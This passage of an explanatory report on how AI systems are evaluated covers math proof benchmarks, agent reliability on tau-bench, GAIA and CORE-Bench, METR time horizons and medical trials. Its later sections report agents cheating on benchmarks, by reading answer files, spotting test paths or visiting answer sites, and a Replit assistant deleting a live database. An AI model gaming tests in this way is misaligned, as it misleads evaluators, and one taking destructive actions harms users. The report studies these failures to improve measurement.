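The test's instruction to "try to prove" each statement may push models towards failure. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested this by asking three models to judge whether statements were true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 60.7% of the false statements and 81.3% of the true ones, although it had scored only about 14% when asked for proofs. It could often detect that a statement was false, but did not point this out when asked to prove it. The weakest of the three, Step 3.5 Flash, did slightly worse than guessing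 even when asked directly, so it probably couldn't tell which statements were false. The original instruction is still a fair test of ordinary use, since a researcher who asks for a proof usually believes the statement.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, so a confident tone can't hide a gap and no grader has to judge whether a step is "trivial". In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician recommends this kind of software and would never trust a language model's proof without verifying it.

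Lean does not check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a theorem concerns numbers greater than 10, but a translation error also requires them to be less than 5. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it. A formula copied from a paper may also change meaning, because in Lean 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared to be natural numbers.

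ArXivLean, another MathArena benchmark, has 41 theorems from recent papers and several safeguards against such mismatches. GPT-5.4 translated the theorems into Lean, each translation had to pass faithfulness checks by two models, and a person reviewed the result. The grading software replaces the model's version of the theorem with the original. It also rejects proofs that add axioms or redefine familiar notation, since either could make a theorem easier to prove.

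The best score on ArXivLean was 17.1%. This is a poor measure of how many proofs the models could have written in ordinary language, because a single theorem may need thousands of lines of code and the models had a limited number of tool calls. Formal proof makes false successes very rare, but a model with a sound argument can still fail.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, that only some of the proofs had a Lean version, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. By contrast, Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results in a smaller August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical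 computer science*, had complete Lean proofs, with no step left as "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument.

Corrections began the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, since nobody could have checked them all in a day.

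Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, more than 200 have no Lean version and depend on human readers. A Lean check would catch a sign error inside a proof, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that the result is new and worth having.

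Independent review has barely started. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), a Russian-language report, summarises an article from The Conversation whose author describes a senior colleague's attempt to read one manuscript on a problem he knew well. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it if he were refereeing it for a journal. She also showed one of the results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled it a serious hallucination. Models have a poor record as graders, so that label is weak evidence unless an expert confirms it.

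Even if most of the proofs are sound, the release does not measure reliability. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the collection shows what the model can achieve at its best. Someone who gives the model a new problem needs to know how often the proofs it presents as finished are correct. Measuring that would require experts to check a random sample of all such proofs.

### Errors in the answer key

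Final-answer benchmarks don't require anyone to mark proofs, but their reference answers must be correct. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, originally had 350 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350.

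Like the suspected errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a wrong answer key would have lowered even a perfect mathematician's score. She could not have shown that she was right, because the grading program compares only final answers. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores for all the models and left the rankings broadly similar. Wrong keys therefore seem to have lowered all the models' scores by roughly similar amounts.

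A benchmark is especially likely to contain errors when its designers look for problems that no model can solve, as OpenAI's audit of hard SWE-bench tasks also suggests. MathArena's Apex set contains contest problems that four leading models all failed in every attempt. At a late stage the set had 24 problems, and closer checking showed that half were flawed.

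## Running the same agent task many times

A company that lets an AI agent handle refunds needs the right result every time a customer asks, whereas a mathematician looking for a proof needs only one correct attempt. Testers can estimate how often an agent will succeed by giving it the same task repeatedly, but most benchmark scores come from a single run.

### A simulated customer service desk

*τ-bench* (or tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent talks to this customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The retail part of the benchmark has 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change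 records, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. The other part simulates an airline.

When the benchmark appeared, even leading agents such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. They were also inconsistent. In the retail part, their chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was below 25%.

Checking the database is fast and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but it can reward inaction. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. This is probably because the airline's policy forbids some requests, and the correct response to those leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing would also get the same result every time a task was repeated.

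The simulated customer is another source of error. Caban describes a study that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Agents did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, a difference that would not appear in a test with only the latter.

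### Three agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose three agents each succeed in 90% of their runs. Agent A has a 90% chance on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest. Agent C always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. For B, the chance of eight successes in a row, averaged over the tasks, is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8 = 0.58

| Agent | Accuracy | All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | At least 1 of 8 succeeds (pass@8) | Outcome consistency |
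|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| B | 90% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| C | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Pass@8 is useful when someone can pick out a successful attempt, as a programmer can by running tests. C is the worst of the three by pass@8, but the best by pass^8.

The last column is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group whose account of reliability the first section described. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

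(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 for a task that always ends the same way and 0 for a task the agent completes half the time. For A it is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. The measure treats consistent failure the same as consistent success, so an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k of those runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 instead gives 0.64, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. Estimating pass^8 from groups of runs takes at least eight runs of every task, which is expensive when each run lasts many minutes.

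### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that remained after an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50. They also used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. Each question has one short answer that a program can check.

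The paper specifies five runs of each task at temperature 0, except for reasoning models, which don't let users set the temperature. An agent can give different results even at temperature 0, because small rounding errors vary with the load on the server. In GAIA, the web pages may also change.

In further runs, the researchers used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. They also made some tool calls fail with time-outs or server errors and, in separate runs, changed the names of data fields and the format of dates. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

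The final version of the paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, corrects the consistency measure. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the earlier formula scored a task 0 unless all its runs ended the same way. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored no better than a coin toss, and the average was the share of tasks with a unanimous result. The new formula gives four out of five a score of 0.36. With few runs, its scores tend to be somewhat too high. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

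### What improved and what did not

The table shows an early model and two recent ones from OpenAI. Calibration here is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rules.

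| Model and release | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | tau-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | tau-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | tau-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
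| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The tau-bench figures come from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The rows for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 on that page were identified from the averages in the tracker.

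Compliance on tau-bench improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, slightly above medium severity on the researchers' scale, which weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1.

Calibration also improved, but the tau-bench figures may overstate how much better the models' confidence estimates became. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the calibration gap. That sum is about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku (20.5% + 67.1%), 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. An agent that reported roughly 90% confidence after every task would have shown the same improvement just by becoming more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence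 in all the agents on tau-bench, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models. Progress was more genuine on GAIA, where one model with 68.5% accuracy had a calibration score of 0.97.

Discrimination is harder to raise by accuracy alone, and it did not improve on GAIA. The three most accurate models, with 73% to 79% accuracy, had discrimination scores between 0.57 and 0.72, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73 with 13% accuracy. The strongest agents' confidence ratings would be of little help to someone who wanted to check only the doubtful answers.

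Outcome consistency changed least. With five runs, a task whose results split four to one scores 0.36, and one that splits three to two scores 0.04. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.60 on GAIA, so between 42% and 63% of the questions had mixed results. It can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly in all five runs, although its accuracy was 62.8%.

Agents were more consistent in what they did than in the order they did it. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using similar kinds of action from run to run and 0.53 for taking them in a similar order. It scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources, which implies that quantities such as cost and running time typically varied by about half of their average. Such variation matters to a company that has to set a budget or explain to an auditor how the agent reached a decision. The researchers accept that variety may be an advantage for brainstorming.

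Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. GPT-5.2 kept 73% of its original accuracy on reworded GAIA questions, and GPT-5.5 kept 91%.

The good results with failing tools come from a mild test. The software set 20% of tool calls to fail, but according to the published outline of its code, it then retried each one up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls would end in a lasting failure. An agent that made ten calls would have about a one in five chance of encountering one. Rabanser and colleagues say their changes to the environment cover only a small part of what agents face in use.

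### Small gains or large ones

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall index averages consistency, robustness and a combined score for calibration and discrimination. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.69 on it, and the best model scored 0.87. Including robustness, which is a third of the index, makes this gain look smaller, because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 on that part and later models had little room to improve.

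The choice of consistency measure also affects the conclusion. The three tau-bench accuracies in the table correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78, and none corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 130. The results therefore appear to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five that the paper specifies. The consistency scores also fit three runs. They imply that seven tasks had mixed results for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5, so the 2024 and 2026 models differ in outcome consistency by only two tasks.

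By the same numbers, Claude 3 Haiku solved between one and three of the 26 tasks in all three runs, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. Pass^3 therefore rose from at most 12% to at least 69%. A company that wants requests handled correctly every time would consider this a large improvement. Mixed results hardly became rarer, but Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks in every run.

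The results on GAIA support the researchers' conclusion better. Accuracy almost doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60 and discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model an overall reliability of 0.89 on tau-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, so a result from one benchmark doesn't carry over to the other. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, and an agent that searches the web slightly differently can reach a different answer.

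The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. It accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface, which may have handicapped the reasoning models, as in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has yet shown that the twelve measures predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given warning of well-known incidents, such as when an AI assistant from the software firm Replit deleted a company's live database. But they matched each incident to a measure afterwards and did not test the products involved.

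### When high accuracy is enough

The researchers describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but they accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. We can calculate how close to perfect an agent must be before its accuracy alone is enough to show that it is reliable. An agent with average accuracy a has the lowest possible outcome consistency, (2a − 1)², and the lowest possible pass^8, a^8, when it has the same chance of success on every task.

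| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

An accuracy score of 80% is weak evidence about an agent's consistency. A score of 99% is strong evidence of consistency over eight repetitions, but not over a hundred. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each attempt will succeed on all 100 attempts only 37% of the time. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much damage the remaining 1% of attempts can do.

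In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (June 2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues examined agents near the top of this range on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a new harness and people corrected some grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues argue that a benchmark can still be useful when the leading agents' accuracies are too close to separate.

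They ran five OpenAI models five more times each on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent in both its results and its token use, and more accurate agents were generally more consistent. This seems to contradict the Princeton study, which included several of the same researchers. But part of the relation is arithmetic, because the lowest possible outcome consistency rises from 0.48 to 0.90 as accuracy rises from 84.6% to 97.4%, the range of these agents' accuracies in the main results. Five agents from one company are too few to conclude much more.

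The agents' confidence ratings were much less encouraging. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. They were therefore underconfident by about 61 points, whereas the agents on tau-bench had been overconfident. Their confidence varied with the number of tool error messages they had seen, which was unrelated to success. No agent was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. With only about 70 failures in some 975 runs, a weak ability to do this would be hard to detect, but one strong enough to provide a useful warning would probably have shown up.

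Unreliable confidence is less of a problem when a person works with the agent. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people with an agent's help finished about twice as fast as people without it. A fifth of the unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit before the person finished.

### Agents that find the answers

Repeated runs can't reveal an agent that gets its score by cheating, because a shortcut that works once will usually work again. The shortcut raises accuracy and makes the results more consistent.

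Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks. In some, an agent could read the required number from output files that were already in the folder, without running the code. They also found errors in 15 tasks, such as a wrong reference answer. The researchers used language models to search the records of the runs for suspicious steps, and people then checked the flagged steps. Most of these problems had gone unnoticed while agents were too weak to reach them.

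Removing the known shortcuts did not lower the scores. One agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, and five others missed one. The researchers also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original benchmark did not cover. Of the 12 agents tested on these, two solved every task and the weakest solved 16. CORE-Bench's high scores therefore seem to reflect a skill that carries over to other fields.

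The Princeton group found similar gaps in its own GAIA harness before the final version of its study. The folder with each question's files also held the correct answer, which the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell it was being tested. In many runs, it went straight to a website that hosts the GAIA answers. The group removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked the best-known sites that host copies.

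The audit also found a fault in the opposite direction, a missing software component that made the agent fail every task involving an Excel file. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, since the agent fails every time. The harness can therefore make both measures wrong, and the only way to notice is to read what the agent did.

### Time horizons

METR summarises an agent's success rates as a task length. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

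On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, so these two points determine the whole curve. They imply a success rate of about 71% on tasks that take a person an hour, and a 90% time horizon of about 7 minutes. The 7-minute figure is an extrapolation, but it shows how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required success rate rises above 50%.

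An 80% time horizon, like an accuracy score, doesn't show how reliably an agent solves a given task. If the horizon is half an hour, the agent might solve the same four out of five half-hour tasks every time, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each one. Distinguishing these cases requires running the same tasks repeatedly and reporting the results for each task separately.

Cheating can distort these estimates far more than it distorts an ordinary score. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate also requires extending the curve far beyond the length of most of the tasks.

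Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task without cheating, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving those runs out would also bias the estimate if the model cheats mainly on tasks that are hard for it. Testers could get a better estimate by closing the loophole and running the tasks again, as the Princeton group did with GAIA.

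## Medicine: exam scores and results with real users

Most of the tests described so far measure an AI system working alone. In medicine, researchers have also measured the results when patients and clinicians use one, and these have often been much less impressive than the exam scores.

Models' scores on medical exams are now close to the maximum. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examinations of 2019 and 2025, and all four got between 95.6% and 97.2% right. But an exam question supplies the important facts about a patient, while someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which facts to mention and what to do with the reply.

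### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording its design and analysis plan in advance. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described in the first section.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice.

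The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers later gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

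| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did far worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which means that at most about 48% of the control group named one. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

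The fall from 95% to under 34.5% may exaggerate the loss in accuracy, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition can give a long list, which has more chances of a match. The question about the level of care allowed only one answer, and accuracy on it fell less, from an average of 56.3% to under 44.2%.

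### Where the information was lost

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario, so participants probably left out necessary facts. At best, about half of the participants who received a relevant suggestion included one in their answer.

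Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors learn to ask for such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis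 in 66 cases.

The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In another case, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o gave the first participant dangerous advice, to lie down in a dark room, and told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue that partly justifies the different answers.

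### Exam questions and simulated patients

To test whether exam scores could have predicted these results, the researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's exam score on a condition with the results of people who had used that model in the matching scenario. The two scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

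Some of this lack of correlation could be noise. Only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points. The trial also included only three models, too few to determine whether models with higher exam scores generally help people more. The size of the gap is better evidence than the missing correlation. An exam question doesn't test the two steps at which information was lost, because it supplies all the patient's facts and nobody has to act on the answer.

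A benchmark could include those steps by simulating the patient. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use simple language and rely on the other model's help. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

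The simulation was also little help in finding the difficult scenarios. A 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only two or three points when people chose a level of care, and to no difference in how often they named a relevant condition. A likely reason is that one model describes a case much the same way each time, while people leave out different things. The simulated customers in tau-bench have a similar weakness.

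The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone with real chest pain. On the other hand, they were not frightened. The models date from 2024, and better ones may ask more questions. The limited evidence on newer products is not reassuring. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the system advised patients to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care.

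### Taking away the right answer

Other researchers have changed the exam questions to test whether models get high scores by recognising familiar patterns. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68.

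All six models did worse. The two reasoning models fell least, with DeepSeek-R1 dropping from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. But the new version may be harder. In the original, the model only has to rate the right option above the others, while in the new version it has to reject every other option to choose "none of the above". If it rejects each of three options correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. Many exam questions also ask for the best next step, and once the best option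 is gone, the second best may look acceptable. Models may also have learned from other tests that "none of the above" is usually wrong.

The experiment therefore shows that the scores depend heavily on the format, but it does not show that the models had memorised the answers. The researchers could have asked doctors to take both versions, to measure how much harder the new one is for people. They could also have repeated the substitution on questions written after the models were trained, to rule out recall.

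### Removing images and reordering options

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran a wider set of stress tests at Microsoft Research on multiple-choice questions that include medical images. They first removed the images from 743 questions from the journal NEJM and 1,141 from JAMA. GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text, which would explain the smaller drop. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

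The researchers then picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. With five options, guessing should give 20%. They also shuffled the options, with and without the image:

| Model | Image, original order | Image, shuffled | No image, original order | No image, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
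| o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Without the image, four of the models still scored well above 20%, more than chance would explain. They may have memorised some of the questions, which are online, but a doctor who always guessed the most common diagnosis might also beat 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing. The prompt asked only for the chosen option, which encouraged the other models to guess.

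Another test makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. A model that had memorised which diagnosis belongs to a question should still recognise the correct answer. But without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing, when all four wrong options were replaced. It seems to have used the original set of options as a clue. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

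Shuffling the options is the fairest of these tests because it doesn't make the medical question any harder or easier. The models lost accuracy mainly when the image was missing, and by no more than 11 questions out of 175. With the image, three of the five improved by a few points, GPT-4o hardly changed, and o4-mini lost six questions. Differences this small could easily be chance, although Gu and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models are brittle.

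Scores fell most when the researchers swapped the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became correct. GPT-5 dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models may have associated the questions with their old answers, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. Any hint in the unchanged text would also still favour the old answer. GPT-5 still scored far above the 20% expected from guessing, so it must often have used the new image.

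### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

Medical software had a gap between reported and actual performance before language models. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a probability of between 0.76 and 0.83 that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it.

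In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. About 7% of stays involved sepsis, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

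In 2022 Epic revised the model and began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This addresses differences between hospitals, but much of the original model's apparent accuracy came from signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis, and an alarm adds little at that point. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original model's predictions were close to chance when they counted only those made before clinicians began treating the patient for sepsis.

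### A second check in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence that language models can improve care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes during a visit. It displays a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

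In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%.

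The physicians judged written records, and a tool that reminds officers to fill in missing details could improve the records more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

A stricter trial followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and tracked their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated five fewer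 failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The quality of the visits did improve. In 2,000 records that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher. Most primary care patients recover whatever care they receive, so even better diagnosis may prevent few failures within two weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A 14-day trial could easily miss the benefit of such a referral.

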